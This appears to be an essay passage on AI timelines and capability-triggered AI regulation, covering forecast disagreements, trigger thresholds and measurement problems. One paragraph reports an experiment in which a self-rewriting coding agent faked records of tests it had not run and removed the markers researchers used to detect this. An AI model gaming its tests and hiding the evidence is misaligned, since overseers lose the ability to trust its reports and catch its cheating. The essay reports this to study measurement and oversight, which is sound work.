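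The numbers are weak. MacAskill and Taylor call some of them "illegible guesses" and say that repeating the exercise on another day could reverse the ranking. Much of the fall in value after 2035 comes from their assumption that China would have more influence, and not everybody would give that as much weight. Taylor's estimates for 2045 also multiply to 0.16, not the 0.14 she gives, so the value for 2035 is about 75% higher than for 2045, rather than 93%. The method is more useful than the numbers because it makes people ask what else has to go right for their work to matter.

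A commenter on Ord's *Broad timelines* on the Effective Altruism Forum agreed with much of the essay but thinks most people should focus on short timelines, partly because it is easier to plan for a world that has changed less. In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney says people in key government jobs and at leading AI companies should concentrate on very early dates, and high-school students on later ones, even if they all agree on how likely each date is.

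That division makes sense for regulation. A commerce secretary can prepare for AGI in 2027 in ways that a law student can't. A law written for 2035 shouldn't depend on which companies lead today, because Ord thinks others may have overtaken them by then. Supporters of regulation should also be careful about naming dates, because if 2027 passes without AGI, many people who heard about *AI 2027* will conclude that it was wrong about everything.

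*Enough about AI timelines* argues that a measure is probably too fragile if every new forecast changes whether it is worth having. Incident reporting and better security meet this standard because they would be useful in almost any year. But the standard is too harsh on measures that could be very effective if they start in time, such as the AI Futures Project's cap on research, whose estimated delay of about a year depends on starting in January 2027.

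### Rules triggered by capability instead of a date

澎湃新闻 reports that Hassabis told the *Wall Street Journal* in October that rushing to legislate before people understand a technology almost inevitably produces bad rules, and that wrong regulation is worse than none. In June he had called for "smart regulation" that was "fleet-footed" enough to keep up, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026). Both statements are hard to reconcile with his forecast, because if AGI is two to three years away and a law takes two years, lawmakers who wait until they understand AGI will act too late.

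Lawmakers could pass a law now that takes effect only when AI reaches a certain measured ability. The slow work of getting the votes would then be done before the danger arrived. If AI progress stalled, companies would never have to comply, so passing the law early would put little burden on them.

Governments would need other preparations for this to work. *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026) describes a RAND strategy for keeping America's options open because nobody knows which path AI will take. It includes monitoring computing power, building technology to verify agreements, training regulators and writing "break-glass" plans for emergencies. All of these shorten the time the government would need to carry out whatever it later decides to do.

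#### How early the trigger must be

A trigger has to go off early enough that the response is ready before the danger arrives. Suppose AI becomes dangerous when its task time horizon reaches a work-year, or 2,000 hours, and the response takes a year to put in place. If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in that year, so lawmakers should set the trigger at 250 hours.

If the horizon started doubling every two months, it would grow 64-fold in a year, and the right trigger would be about 31 hours. Under a law that still set the trigger at 250 hours, the government would have only six months to do a year's work. This mistake would matter much less if the government could respond faster. If the response took two months, the right trigger would be about 1,400 hours at the slower pace and 1,000 at the faster one. Lawmakers may therefore gain more from preparing a quick response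 than from arguing over the exact threshold.

Progress can also jump past a threshold. On July 24, the highest score on the latest ARC-AGI test was 30.2%, according to Live Science. By September 3, GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9%. A law triggered by a score of 50% would have been well short of taking effect on the first date and far too late by the second, less than six weeks later.

#### What to measure

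Nobody knows whether 2,000 hours is the dangerous level, and METR can't reliably measure 50% horizons above 16 hours. A law could instead use the speed of AI research, taking effect once a company improved its models twice as fast as before. But METR's estimate for Anthropic was so uncertain that Anthropic's lawyers could deny the company had reached that threshold, while the government's lawyers could argue that the company had passed it months ago.

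AI systems may also interfere with the measurement. Kahn describes the Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 experiment by the startup Sakana AI and the researcher Jeff Clune in which a coding agent repeatedly rewrote its own software. Over 80 rounds, its score on a programming benchmark rose from 20% to 50%. It also sometimes faked records of tests it hadn't run. When the researchers rewarded it for faking less, it often did, but in some cases it removed the markers they used to detect the cheating. They discovered this because they could see every change to the code, which outside testers often can't.

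Measuring foreign models is harder still because, as the Centre for Future Generations points out, satellites can't show what a data center's software is doing. An American trigger based on ability would therefore work best for American companies that give evaluators access, and might miss a Chinese model.

Lawmakers could guard against a missed trigger by adding a date, so that a rule took effect when AI reached the threshold or in January 2029, whichever came first. They could also make companies prove that a model was below the threshold, instead of making the government prove the opposite. Both would cause more false alarms. A false alarm that led to extra testing would delay a company by a few weeks, but one that led to a long pause could do the damage wolajacy fears. It would therefore make sense to set a low threshold for testing and a much higher one for stopping development.
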